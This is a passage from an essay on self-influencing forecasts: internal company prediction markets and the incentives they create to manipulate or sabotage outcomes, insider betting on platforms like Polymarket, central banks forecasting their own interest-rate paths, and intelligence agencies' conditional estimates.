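Cowgill and Zitzewitz also knew who worked on each project and, from a survey, who those workers' friends were. Project members and their friends made about 10% of the trades. Their trades leaned towards optimism, though for the members this lean could have been due to chance. The trades of both groups were not systematically profitable or unprofitable.

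Software engineers at the California headquarters who had been at Google for some time were less optimistic than other traders and made more money. Programmers overall earned about 9 cents more per share than comparable colleagues who didn't program. These programmers knew how Google built software, but most had no personal stake in the project they were betting on. A director who wants to know when a product will ship might therefore learn more from engineers on other teams than from the product's own team.

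None of this shows whether betting changed how anyone worked. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to choose at random which goals would have markets, then compare how often Google met goals with and without them. They gave up because Google had so few suitable goals that the experiment could only have detected an implausibly large effect.

Siemens had tried markets on project deadlines some years earlier, and a 1998 report on them is the first empirical study of company markets that Cowgill and Zitzewitz cite. Siemens employees traded directly with one another, as Google's did. The other two companies that Cowgill and Zitzewitz analyze are a more useful comparison because their traders had less influence over the results.

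Control over the outcome may cause some of the traders' optimism, but it is clearly not the only source. At Koch, 57 employees traded on commodity prices, economic statistics and elections, which they couldn't control, and their prices showed almost no bias. Ford's employees bet on whether focus groups would like possible new car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner. They couldn't decide what a focus group would like either, but they overpriced the features by about 11 cents on average. The Ford data cover only 15 days, so the traders had little time to learn.

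### Odds that changed the plan

At a company-wide meeting, a senior Google executive talked about the company's goal of hiring someone to lead an important new project, which it had missed for six quarters in a row. He had noticed the harsh odds in the internal market and joked that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Management had since changed its plans for the new team and the type of candidate it wanted. Google filled the post that quarter.

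The market's odds may have helped to bring about the hire, and Google wanted them to have some influence. The company displayed the prices on the home page of its internal website, partly to show employees which goals management cared about. The executive might have changed the plan after six failures even without the market. But if the traders had expected him to react as he did, they should have bid the price up.

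Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management shut down or limited an internal market after its prices pointed to problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known disaster. The managers may not have wanted anyone to measure their project's prospects in advance, or they may already have known about the problems and not wanted to discourage the staff. A price that reveals an important failure may also count as inside information, which would restrict employees' trading in the company's stock.

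### The incentive to make a bet come true

The manager's honest 60% forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.24. Sempere and Lawsen point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) that someone who wants a good average score should skip questions like this, even if she knows the exact probability, because nobody can expect a loss below 0.24 on them. But if the manager can guarantee that the launch fails, she can report 0% and get a loss of 0.

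Guaranteeing success and reporting 100% would score just as well, but it is usually much easier to ruin a launch than to guarantee one.

A trader who can decide whether a launch succeeds can make more money from failure than from success. Suppose shares that pay $1 if the launch succeeds trade at 90 cents. A bet on success costs her 90 cents a share and makes a profit of 10 cents, while a bet against the launch costs 10 cents and makes 90 cents if it fails. Sabotage is most profitable per share when everyone else is confident that the launch will succeed.

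The size of the prize also matters. A Google engineer could win perhaps $100 in a raffle, while her salary and reputation depended on finishing projects. Google's experience is therefore reassuring about small prizes, but it is little evidence of what employees would do if they could win a year's pay.

### Optimists who help and pessimists who sabotage

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) describes a company whose employees bet on whether a project will finish on time and can all affect whether it does. They start with different opinions. Each receives some private information, learns what she can from the price, and then decides how much to bet and how much effort to put into helping or hindering the project. Effort costs the same in either direction, and each extra unit costs more than the last.

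Traders who have bet on the project's success help it, and those who have bet against it sabotage it. How much effort they put in depends on the gap between their own belief and the market price.

Suppose two employees dislike risk equally. If the optimist thinks the project has a 33% chance and the pessimist thinks it has an 11% chance, the price in this model will be 20 cents. Expressed as odds, the price (1 to 4) is midway between the optimist's belief (1 to 2) and the pessimist's (1 to 8). But the optimist is 13 percentage points away from the price and the pessimist only 9, so the optimist works harder for success than the pessimist works against it. If the burden of effort rises with its square, she works one and a half times as hard, and the project becomes more likely to succeed than it would be without the market.

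At a price of 80 cents, the positions are reversed and the sabotage is stronger than the help. The two efforts cancel exactly only at 50 cents. The market therefore makes unlikely projects somewhat more likely to succeed and likely ones somewhat less likely. The two employees also waste whatever effort goes into cancelling each other out.

In the model, the price reflects this helping and sabotage, so it still gives the director a sound forecast of the project, even though his market has altered it. Ottaviani and Sørensen warn that the price could be biased if traders had a different attitude to risk from the one in the model.

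They also assume that everyone can raise or lower the probability of the outcome equally. At Google, many of the optimists worked on the project or knew someone who did, while many of those betting against it worked elsewhere. If the bets affected the work at all, they may have encouraged more help than sabotage.

### Two voters and a perfectly accurate price

Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that each trader ignores her own effect on the price. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das consider two people who take theirs into account. For example, suppose Alice and Bob will each vote on whether a product is ready to launch, and a market forecasts the share of yes votes, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Alice and Bob each have a private opinion of the product.

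Alice trades before the vote, and Bob may trade after her. If Bob doesn't trade, he votes honestly. If he does trade, he votes for whatever makes him the most money, as Alice always does. They trade with an automated market maker, which pays each of them for improving on the previous price. In one version of the payment rule, someone who moves the price from p to the actual result r earns (r − p)².

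The price starts at 0.5. If Alice raises it, a higher result will pay her more, so Bob can be sure she will vote yes. If she raises it to 0.75, Bob has two good options.

- He can raise the price to 1 and vote yes, which earns him (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625.
- He can lower the price to 0.5 and vote no, which also earns him 0.0625.

Alice raises the price only to 0.75, where Bob is just willing to vote yes with her. If she had raised it to 0.9, he would have earned 0.01 by voting yes and 0.16 by voting no. They both vote yes, the final price of 1 matches the outcome exactly, and Alice takes three-quarters of the profit.

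The director learns almost nothing about the product from this price, even though the market's record would look flawless. Bob ignores his own opinion. Alice chooses between yes and no by guessing how Bob would vote if he were honest, in case he doesn't trade.

Alice does best to move the price to her estimate of the result only if Bob is very unlikely to trade. The director can then usually work out her private opinion from the price. If Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob honestly favours the launch, she will count on his collusion unless the chance that he stays out of the market is above 95%. With the logarithmic version of the payment, Chakraborty and Das calculate thresholds of 83% and 96% in two other examples.

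Real projects usually depend on more than two people, and someone with little influence has little reason to behave like this. The model fits best when a few people decide the result and most of them can bet. Chakraborty and Das mention Augur, a betting platform where the people who vote on how a market should pay out can also bet in it.

### Scores that never reward harm

The director could try to pay for forecasts in a way that gives nobody a reason to sabotage the launch. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) identify the proper scoring rules with this property and show that, in the worst case, using them with n forecasters costs on the order of n times as much as an ordinary scheme.

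For example, suppose the director pays each forecaster $100 minus $100 times her Brier loss. Someone who reports 10% gets $99 if the launch fails and $19 if it succeeds, so she would like it to fail. The director can fix this, at a cost, by promising her a further $100 if the launch succeeds. She would then get $119 for success and $99 for failure, and success would pay at least as much as failure whatever she reported. The bonus doesn't depend on her report, so it doesn't weaken her incentive to report honestly.

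But the director has to offer a bonus to everyone who might sabotage the launch, and with ten forecasters that could cost $1,000 for one launch. The market maker in Alice and Bob's game is cheaper because it pays only for improvements on the previous price. Its total loss has a fixed limit, however many people trade.

In *Predicting Your Own Effort*, Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012) apply a similar idea to completion times. A worker could finish late on purpose to fulfil her own prediction, so they look for scores that reward both honest forecasts and finishing sooner.

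For a project that takes less than ten weeks, one such score is 100 − 20t + 2tf − f², where f is the forecast and t is the time taken, both in weeks. A worker who predicts six weeks and takes six scores 16. If she finishes in four, she scores 32, even though her forecast was wrong. She still can't gain by giving a false forecast, because her expected score is highest when f is the average time she expects to take.

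Bacon and colleagues also consider a manager who reports the forecast on the worker's behalf. If the scoring is careless, the two could agree to forecast a late date and have the worker slow down to finish on it. Giving both people scores of this kind can prevent such collusion.

Both schemes need someone to say in advance which outcome is better. That is easy for a launch but much harder for an election or a pause in AI development. Neither scheme can protect a company whose employees can place larger bets elsewhere.

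### The Coinbase earnings call

On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, was finishing a call with investors about the company's quarterly results. According to DL News, he told them he had been distracted by following a prediction market on what Coinbase would say during the call. He then read out a list: "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3."

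People had bet $84,000 on these words on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction market platforms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). Anyone who had bet against a word not yet said on the call now stood to lose. The stunt drew a lot of attention from cryptocurrency users online, and Fortune (2025) asked whether market manipulation was funny.

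This outcome was very easy to manipulate because one person controlled it completely, could see the bets, and lost nothing by reading out the words. In the models, people change outcomes to make money, but someone might also do it as a joke or to make a point, and keeping the stakes small wouldn't stop them.

### Betting on secrets

Armstrong could decide the outcome, while other traders seem to have known about decisions before the public did. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes six new Polymarket accounts that bought shares in the hours before Iran's strike on Israel in October 2024, some for as little as ten cents. They made about $1.2 million. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the owners had inside information.

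In January 2026, the United States carried out a military operation in Venezuela, and people had bet on related markets shortly beforehand. On 23 April, US prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army, with using classified information about the operation to make roughly $409,881 from thirteen Polymarket trades. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* calls this the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. Prosecutors still have to prove the charge.

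Suspicions of insider trading extend beyond the military. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) also mentions case studies of company announcements and regulatory decisions. Polymarket accounts don't show their owners' real names, which makes it hard to tell an insider from someone who guessed well.

*ForesightFlow* (2026) describes platforms such as Polymarket as a legal grey area, where ordinary bans on insider trading apply only awkwardly. A soldier who bets on a secret operation is a relatively clear case, because he has a duty to keep the secret. It is less clear how a rule about confidential information would apply to Armstrong, who could have decided on his list a minute before he read it out and was free to say those words on his own company's call. To cover cases like his, a rule would have to ban people from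 betting on outcomes they control, and even that wouldn't apply to someone who changes the result without placing a bet.

### Which questions to refuse

A platform can also refuse to list bets that are easy to manipulate. Since 2000, the Commodity Exchange Act has required US futures exchanges to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. On any ordinary reading, a bet on whether one man will say "Web3" fails that test, because he can decide the outcome himself.

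The best-known dispute over such questions began in 2003, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed a Policy Analysis Market for forecasting events in world politics. Shah and Steinhardt, in *Predictions Affecting Outcomes*, report that one of the proposal's examples was the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. In principle, a killer could have bet that Arafat would die and collected the winnings. Shah and Steinhardt doubt that this was a real danger, since nobody would take such a risk for about $300. A public outcry nevertheless ended the project. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) adds that the market would not have allowed bets on where or when terrorists would attack.

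For other reasons, Google ran no markets on projects it had to keep secret from most employees, or on the goals that mattered most for its share price, such as revenue from advertising auctions.

A platform could judge whether a question is safe by checking whether a trader could win enough to make changing the result worth her while. A market on the number of Gmail users passes this test easily, because a single employee would struggle to change the number by much. A market on whether a particular manager will approve a launch tomorrow fails if the manager can bet more than a trivial sum. A question that passes when traders can win $300 may fail when they can win $400,000, so the platform would have to repeat the test as a market grows.

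Even when a contract is carefully worded and pays out according to something as seemingly objective as an asset's market price, a trader may be able to move that price just before the contract settles. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that this takes money from other bettors and makes the asset's price less informative, so it also harms some people who never placed a bet.

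### Do insiders make prices more accurate?

Some people defend insider trading in prediction markets by arguing that a forecast should use the best information available. If a soldier knows about tomorrow's operation, his bets make the price more accurate. Prices in Google's prediction markets seem to have become more accurate partly because well-informed engineers bet against their optimistic colleagues.

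Research on price manipulation offers some support. A price manipulator tries to move the price without changing the event, perhaps to make a candidate look popular. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* cites laboratory markets in which other traders expected such attempts and allowed for them, so prices stayed accurate. Manipulators can also improve accuracy, because their mistaken bets give informed people more to gain by trading.

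In 2017, a firm called Delphi Analytica, which may not have been a real pollster, published a fake poll showing the musician Kid Rock leading Senator Debbie Stabenow by 30% to 26% in Michigan. Sempere and Lawsen report that shares in her re-election on the betting site PredictIt fell from 78 cents to 63, then recovered to 70 by the end of the day. Anyone who distrusted the poll could buy cheap shares and push the price back up.

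This correction depends on the manipulator being wrong about the event. If Delphi Analytica had been able to decide the election, the people who bought at 63 cents would have lost their money. The evidence on price manipulation therefore gives little reassurance when traders control the outcome. The final price may then be very accurate, as it was for Alice and Bob, but only because the traders made the outcome match it.

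The defence works better for people who know the outcome but can't change it. Even then, their information may arrive too late to be useful. Even if the six accounts belonged to insiders, they were still buying at ten cents within hours of the Iranian strike, so anyone relying on the market had very little warning. Trading on secret information can also do harm even when it makes the price more accurate, because a sudden jump in the odds of a raid could warn its target and put the soldiers in danger.

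Insiders may also drive away other traders. People who suspect they are betting against someone who already knows the answer have good reason to stop, and without them an insider has nobody to trade with.

It is hard to measure how much insiders contribute. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* tried to estimate how much information had reached the price before the event in eighteen markets on the 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran. Only one market had all the data the method needed.

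## Central banks and intelligence agencies that forecast around their own policy

A central bank that forecasts inflation must also forecast its own behaviour, or find a way to avoid doing so. When it raises its interest rate, loans cost more, households and companies spend less, and prices rise more slowly. Most of the effect takes a year or two to appear, so inflation two years from now depends on interest rates that the bank's committee hasn't chosen yet.

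Suppose a central bank's interest rate is 4%. Its economists think inflation in two years will be 3% if the rate stays there, and 2% if the rate rises gradually to 6%. The bank's target is 2% inflation, so it will presumably raise the rate. Before it can publish an inflation forecast, it has to decide which interest rates to assume.

### Three ways to fill in the interest rate

The simplest assumption is that the rate won't change. The Bank of England used it for years after it began publishing inflation forecasts in 1993, and Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, used it until 2005. In the example, the bank would publish 3%. This is a useful warning that the present rate is too low, but nobody at the bank expects inflation to be 3%, because the bank intends to prevent it. The assumption also conflicts with other inputs to the forecast, because exchange rates and mortgage rates already reflect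 what investors expect the bank to do.

A bank can instead assume the interest rate path that financial markets expect, which economists can work out from the prices of contracts tied to future rates. The Bank of England made this its main assumption in August 2004. But the traders who buy and sell these contracts are trying to predict the bank, so the bank bases its forecast on other people's guesses about its own decisions. The prices also include some compensation for risk, which makes them an imperfect measure of what traders expect.

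The market path causes the most trouble when the committee disagrees with it. In February 2024, traders expected the Bank of England to cut its rate by about one percentage point that year. According to investingLive's *Bailey Q&A* (2024), Governor Andrew Bailey said that if the Bank followed the market's path, inflation would be above target for much of the next three years. The Bank had published an inflation forecast based on interest rates it did not intend to set. Experienced readers infer from an above-target forecast that the Bank probably thinks traders expect too many cuts, so the inflation forecast also hints at the Bank's forecast of its own policy.

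The third option is for the bank to publish the interest rate path it expects to follow. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand was the first to do this, in June 1997, followed by Norway's Norges Bank in November 2005 and Sweden's Riksbank in February 2007. The inflation forecast then assumes the interest rates the bank expects to set, and readers can see its plans. But a committee that may struggle to agree on one decision has to agree on two or three years of them. Publishing the path also moves mortgage rates and the exchange rate, so the path has to remain right after markets have reacted to it. And people who have borrowed based on the path may treat it as a promise.

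### Whose mistake is a conditional forecast?

A central bank that bases its inflation forecast on the interest-rate path markets expect only predicts what will happen if rates follow that path, so it has an excuse when the forecast fails. In his speech *Central reservations*, Alan Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, says forecasts like the Bank's are always "what-if" exercises and will naturally miss if the assumed conditions don't come about.

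A central bank can test whether a forecast missed because its assumptions were wrong. In August 2021, the Bank of England badly underestimated how high inflation would be at the end of 2022. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) separates errors caused by the assumptions and new shocks from errors caused by its models and analysis. To measure the effect of the assumptions, staff compared the paths assumed in August 2021 for interest rates, the exchange rate, energy prices and government budgets with what later happened, then ran the differences through the models the Bank had used at the time. According to Taylor, changes in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, along with other global factors, explain much of the error.

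This is a sensible way to attribute the error, but it relies on the models whose accuracy is in question. If a model misestimates how gas prices affect wages, it will also misestimate how much of the error came from gas prices. The Bank also chose its own interest rate, whereas it couldn't have controlled the price of gas, so when the rate departs from the assumed path, the surprise is partly about the Bank's own conduct.

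### How published paths have turned out

Central banks that publish their own interest rate paths can't use this excuse when their rate forecasts are wrong. Those forecasts are accurate only for a few months ahead, even though the banks set the rate.

Goodhart and Lim (2011), in *Interest Rate Forecasts*, examined the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's interest rate forecasts and forecasts derived from market prices in the UK. Both sets were excellent for the next quarter, reasonable for the quarter after that, and useless from then on. They tended to be too low when rates were rising and too high when rates were falling. New Zealand's central bank knew its own intentions, but these depended on economic conditions it couldn't foresee.

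A central bank's published rate path can go out of date quickly. In May 2024, New Zealand's policy rate was 5.5%, and the central bank's path had no cut until the second half of 2025. The bank made its first cut in August 2024 and had lowered the rate to 4.25% by the end of that year.

The Riksbank has the best-known record of failing to forecast its own interest rate. In July 2011 it raised its main rate, then called the repo rate, to 2% and forecast further increases, but it started cutting that December. It kept cutting until the rate was below zero, while still publishing forecasts that the rate would soon rise.

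| Date of forecast | Rate set | What the path showed | Actual rate at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | 2.00% | above 3% by the end of 2013 | 0.75% |
| July 2014 | 0.25% | first rise around the end of 2015 | −0.35% |
| October 2014 | 0.00% | first rise in mid-2016 | −0.50% |
| April 2017 | −0.50% | first rise in mid-2018 | −0.50% |

The board finally decided on a rise in December 2018, and even that only took the rate to −0.25%.

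The Riksbank also forecast its own interest rate less accurately than others did. *A forecast evaluation of the Riksbank's policy‐rate projections* (2020) compares its projections from 2007 to 2019 with forecasts inferred from market prices, and finds the Riksbank's relatively inaccurate, mainly because of 2010–2014. In the Riksbank's own comparison of forecasters for 2011–2020, it was relatively accurate on unemployment and about average on economic growth and inflation, but its forecasts of its own interest rate were the least accurate. The Local's *Riksbank off base with finance crunch rate hikes* (2010) reports an internal review that ranked the Riksbank last of five forecasters of its rate in 2007–2009, when all five expected rates to be higher than they were.

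### Error, news or steering?

The Riksbank's errors have at least three possible explanations. Its board may have been bad at forecasting, unexpected events may have changed what the board ought to do, or the board may have tried to influence markets by publishing paths it didn't quite believe.

Unexpected events were part of the reason the forecasts missed. Interest rates fell across the rich world after 2011, and few people had predicted how far. If twenty forecasts miss because of this fall, they are closer to one mistake than to twenty. The long list of failures is therefore less evidence than it appears to be, and it is hard to judge calibration from it.

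But traders faced the same surprises and forecast interest rates better. The Swedish parliament's finance committee asked King, a former governor of the Bank of England, and Goodfriend, an American economist, to review the Riksbank's policy from 2010. They thought the rate rises up to July 2011 were reasonable. But they judged that in 2012 and 2013 the board was too slow to see how weak the recovery abroad was, and that markets had a much more realistic view of future rates both in Sweden and elsewhere. The board could check the market's view on any working day, so new information can't fully explain the Riksbank's forecast errors. It also gave too little weight to information it already had.

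Steering is harder to test, because a bank would hardly admit to publishing a rate path it didn't believe. The Riksbank had a possible motive in the early years. Its board was worried about household debt and arguably kept rates higher than the inflation target required, and a path that pointed upwards might have discouraged borrowing. By 2015, though, the Riksbank was buying government bonds to push long-term interest rates down and get inflation up, and a path of early rises worked against that policy. If it had been choosing paths for their effect, it should have published lower ones, but its paths kept turning out too high.

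A simpler explanation, which fits both periods, is that the board expected inflation to recover, planned to return interest rates to normal when it did, and published that plan as its forecast. Students who predicted when they would finish their theses made the same kind of mistake. This also explains why the Riksbank was about average at forecasting inflation but worst at forecasting its own rate, since outsiders only had to predict what the board would do and had no plan of their own to be attached to.

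### The Federal Reserve's dots

Since 2012, the US Federal Reserve has published a chart known as the dot plot. Four times a year, each of its policymakers submits a figure for the Fed's interest rate at the end of each of the next few years, and the chart shows each figure as an anonymous dot. The chart looks like a forecast of the Fed's own rate, but it isn't one. When every seat is filled, there are 19 policymakers, of whom only 12 vote on the rate at any meeting.

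Each dot represents the policy that one person thinks is right. The Federal Reserve's *Guide to the Summary of Economic Projections* defines appropriate policy as the path that a participant considers most likely to best achieve the Fed's goals of stable prices and high employment, as she interprets them. Suppose a participant thinks the Fed should raise rates twice this year but expects her colleagues to outvote her. If she follows the instructions, she submits two rises, even though she expects the committee to make none.

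The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) explains that participants base all their projections, including those for inflation, on their own assessments of appropriate policy. One participant may therefore forecast 2% inflation with high interest rates, and another 2% with low ones. The Fed publishes the median inflation and interest rate projections side by side, but the two medians may not match any one participant's forecast.

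In the Fed's June 2026 projections, the median rate for the end of the year was one that no participant had chosen. The Fed's rate was then between 3.50% and 3.75%. Of the 18 participants who submitted dots, nine thought a rise would be appropriate by the end of the year, eight preferred no change and one preferred a cut, according to Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*. With 18 dots, the median is the average of the ninth and tenth. The ninth was no change, or 3.625% as the midpoint of the range, and the tenth was a single quarter-point rise, or 3.875%. Their average is 3.75%, which the Fed rounded to 3.8%. A move of the Fed's usual quarter point would have taken the midpoint from 3.625% straight to 3.875%.

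In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), the new chair, Kevin Warsh, carefully described the rate projection as what the median participant "judges" to be appropriate. A reporter then told him that nine members had suggested they wanted a rise and that markets had taken this as guidance. Fox Business' *Federal Reserve leaves interest rates unchanged as Warsh era begins* (2026) went further, reporting that nine of the "18 voting members" projected a rise. This wording presents a preference as a prediction and counts some non-voting participants as voters.

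Nine dots out of 18 showing a rise also don't imply a 50% chance of one, even if every participant has a vote. Warsh pointed out that his colleagues had submitted the scenario they considered most likely, which may still have a probability below 50%. For example, a participant might see a 40% chance that no change will turn out to be right, a 35% chance that one rise will and a 25% chance that two will. She would put her dot at no change, despite seeing a 60% chance that some rise will be right. If all 18 participants held this view, every dot would be at no change even though they all thought a rise was more likely to be right.

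A 2020 Federal Reserve memo noted that journalists and traders paid a lot of attention to the dots, which don't show uncertainty, and largely ignored the charts that show it.

The dots still contain useful information, because the people who submit them will make or influence the decision, but they can be badly wrong as forecasts. In December 2021, the median dot for the end of 2022 was 0.9%, but the actual rate was over 4.25%. The participants had expected inflation of 2.6% in 2022, and it was more than double that. The rates they submitted may well have been appropriate for the economy they expected.

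A board member's vote reveals even less about where she thinks rates should go. King and Goodfriend noted that the dissenters on the Riksbank's board never voted for a rate more than a quarter of a percentage point below the majority's, and took this as evidence that the board had broadly agreed. Lars Svensson, one of the dissenters, replied in *Two serious mistakes in the Goodfriend and King review of Riksbank monetary policy* that his votes were only first steps towards a much lower path for rates. An observer who knew only his votes would have missed most of the disagreement.

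### Read as a promise

The usual argument against publishing a path is that people take it as a promise. The bank must then choose between following an outdated plan and disappointing everyone who relied on it. Warsh puts some of the blame on the policymakers themselves. According to ECO's *A nova Fed de Warsh* (2026), he told the Senate in April 2026 that Fed policymakers are only human and hold on to their forecasts too long once they have announced them.

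Warsh has another objection. He regards market prices as probably the most important information central bankers have. If the Fed announces its view first and traders spend their time working out what it will do, he argues, their prices only reflect the Fed's own statements back to it, and it gets no independent opinion.

Defenders of the paths can reply that banks often abandon them. In January 2025, Norges Bank said it would probably cut its rate in March. Inflation then came in higher than expected, so the bank left the rate at 4.5% in March and made its first cut in June. The Riksbank also revised its paths repeatedly, so they can't have constrained it much. Its record gives some support to Warsh's milder claim, that people are slow to give up a forecast they have published. But the Riksbank might have been just as slow if it had kept its path private, and there is no way to test this.

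Saphir reports that many Fed policymakers believe greater openness has made their policy more effective, because investors and the public understand what they are trying to do. Warsh suggested that his colleagues didn't feel bound by the interest-rate projections ("dots") they had submitted.

A central bank can also undermine its own policy by saying too little. In October 2026, the Fed left its rate at 3.75% to 4% and Warsh wouldn't discuss December. In Mint's *Warsh is changing the Fed. Its inflation problem remains*, the investment manager Ali Hassan calls this refusal potentially self-defeating, because short-term market rates fell afterwards, and Warsh had been relying on high market rates to restrain the economy. The article also distinguishes between committing to a future decision and explaining what would justify it. A bank can refuse to say whether it will raise rates in December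 and still say that it probably will if inflation stays above 3.5%. That would give traders some guidance without promising a rate rise.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Warsh has moved the Fed towards ending its forecasts of its own policy. In June 2026, the Fed removed guidance about future rates from its statement. Warsh was the only policymaker who didn't submit a rate projection for the dot plot, and he appointed a task force to review the Fed's communications, including the plot. In November, the Fed revised its 2027 calendar (Federal Reserve, 2026), after Warsh announced that one of that year's eight meetings would cover long-term strategy and not include a vote on rates.

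His colleagues still submit dots, but these are already out of date. By the end of November 2026, the median dot from September allowed for only one more rate rise in the near future, according to the German market report *Fed-Zinserhöhung* (2026), while JPMorgan, Bank of America and Deutsche Bank expected three in a row.

The Bank of England has been changing its methods for a different reason, which is that it failed to predict the surge in inflation that followed the pandemic. It asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Fed, to review its forecasting. In April 2024 he recommended that the Bank give less prominence to its central forecast based on the market path, drop the fan charts it used to show uncertainty, and publish more alternative scenarios. The Bank promised to act on all 12 of his recommendations.

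Bernanke raised the option of the Bank publishing its own rate path but left the decision for later. MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* reported that he wanted the Bank to consider it, while Today in the Markets' *Ben Bernanke’s brutal verdict on the Bank of England* said he had avoided the question. In MNI's *Bernanke Forces BOE Rate Path Verdict*, Michael McMahon, an economist who studies central bank communication, argues for a fourth method, which replaces the market path with one based on rules. A rule might, for example, raise the rate by one and a half points for every extra point of inflation. Unlike a constant rate, such a path responds to the economy, and nobody would mistake it for a promise. But the committee doesn't follow a rule, so this inflation forecast would also assume a policy that the Bank may not carry out.

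In April 2026, with energy prices highly uncertain because of the war in Iran, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gave three scenarios instead of a central forecast. Taylor says the Bank had gone without a central forecast only once before in recent memory, in May 2020. In the mildest scenario, energy prices followed the path that markets expected, households cut their spending, and inflation peaked at a little over 3.5%. Scenarios like these show how the Bank might respond to different events, but turning them into a forecast would require a probability for each one.

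The Bank of England still predicts its own decisions, although it doesn't publish a path for its interest rate. In February 2026, its committee voted by five to four to keep the rate at 3.75%. In that month's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), the Bank wrote that the rate was "likely to be reduced further" on the current evidence, but it raised the rate to 4% in November.

The Bank also asks outsiders for predictions. The Bank of England's *Market Participants Survey results* (2026), published in February, reports forecasts that Bank staff collected from 92 firms and other market participants. The members of the committee had no part in designing the questions. On average, respondents gave an 88.9% probability that the rate would stay at 3.75% in February, and it did, although a single changed vote would have produced a cut. Their median forecast for November was 3.25%, which was 0.75 percentage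 points below the actual rate, and three-quarters of them expected 3.25% or less. They had no plan to defend and nobody would have treated their answers as promises, but they were as wrong about the direction as the Bank's own guidance. The war began after they had answered, so new information is a much better explanation for their error than for the Riksbank's.

### Intelligence estimates and American policy

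US intelligence agencies forecast what other governments will do, and by convention they avoid forecasting what their own will do. When a forecast depends on American policy, analysts can assume that current policy will continue, much as a central bank can assume a constant interest rate. They can also estimate what would follow from each of several possible policies.

One reason intelligence analysts avoid forecasting their own government's decisions is the division of labour. US law defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions and activities of foreign governments, organisations and people, and the president already knows what he is planning. Another reason is to protect the analysts' independence. An analyst who gives a 70% chance that the president will back down is judging his resolve, and if the estimate leaks, his opponents will quote it. If she predicts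 that he will send troops, some readers will take this as advice. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for American analysts, prohibits them from shaping their assessments to advocate a policy.

The forecast would also be of little use to its most important reader. A president deciding whether to send troops needs to know what will happen if he does and if he doesn't but, like Spohn's diner, he doesn't need to know how likely he is to send them.

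Other readers, though, may not get the overall probability they need. Suppose analysts think a country has a 10% chance of invading its neighbour if Washington has promised to defend it, and a 40% chance if Washington hasn't. If there is a 50% chance of the promise, the overall chance of an invasion is 25%. If the analysts can't say how likely the promise is, the overall chance could be anything from 10% to 40%. A general deciding how many ships to keep in the region this winter will then have to guess how likely the promise is, although the analysts may be better informed than he is.

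The Cuban missile crisis shows how much an intelligence estimate can depend on American policy. On 19 September 1962, US agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to station nuclear missiles in Cuba, because it had never taken such a risk outside its own territory. The first missiles had probably already arrived. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for the estimate, defended it two years later. His *A Crucial Estimate Relived* argues that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, badly misjudged how the United States would react, and that no estimating method can reliably predict when an opponent is about to make a serious mistake.

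Kent had a point, but his defence also shows that the analysts most needed to estimate what Khrushchev thought President Kennedy would do, since Khrushchev's decision depended on that belief whether or not it was correct. The convention allows such estimates, because a Soviet leader's opinion of American policy is a fact about a foreign government. An analyst can say that Moscow thinks Washington will probably tolerate the missiles without saying whether Moscow is right.

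After American aircraft photographed the missile sites in October, the agencies produced two conditional estimates within two days. *Soviet Reactions to Certain US Courses of Action on Cuba* and *Major Consequences of Certain US Courses of Action on Cuba* considered how the Soviet Union would respond to options including a blockade and an invasion. The analysts thought Soviet forces were somewhat less likely to retaliate outside Cuba after a quick and successful invasion than after a more limited attack. They didn't say which option Kennedy would choose. He announced a blockade on 22 October, so nobody learned whether the analysts were right about an invasion.

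Agencies still use conditional estimates for the same purpose. In January 2007, while American politicians were debating whether to leave Iraq, US intelligence agencies judged that a rapid withdrawal in the next 12 to 18 months would almost certainly lead to a significant increase in sectarian conflict. President Bush sent more troops instead, so this estimate was never tested either. In April 2021, the agencies warned in their annual threat assessment that the Afghan government would struggle to hold off the Taliban if the American-led coalition withdrew its support. President Biden announced the withdrawal the day after they published the assessment, and Kabul fell on 15 August. The agencies were right about the direction of events, but their published warning gave no date or probability for a collapse.

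Analysts can only estimate the effects of policies that someone has thought to ask about. They may also not know about a secret operation that their own government is planning, even if the adversary has noticed the preparations. If the adversary then moves troops in response, an analyst who doesn't know about the operation may think the adversary is preparing to attack.

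## Published forecasts that change the outcome

Voters may read a pollster's forecast before they vote, so she can't leave them out of it the way intelligence analysts can leave their own government's plans out of an estimate. Some voters may switch to the candidate who is ahead (the bandwagon effect), and others may rally to the one who is behind (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues write in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers disagree about how strong these effects are.

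The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people who hear a forecast can act in ways that make it wrong. Herbert Simon and, separately, Grunberg and Modigliani replied in 1954 that a correct public forecast can exist. Simon wrote about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*.

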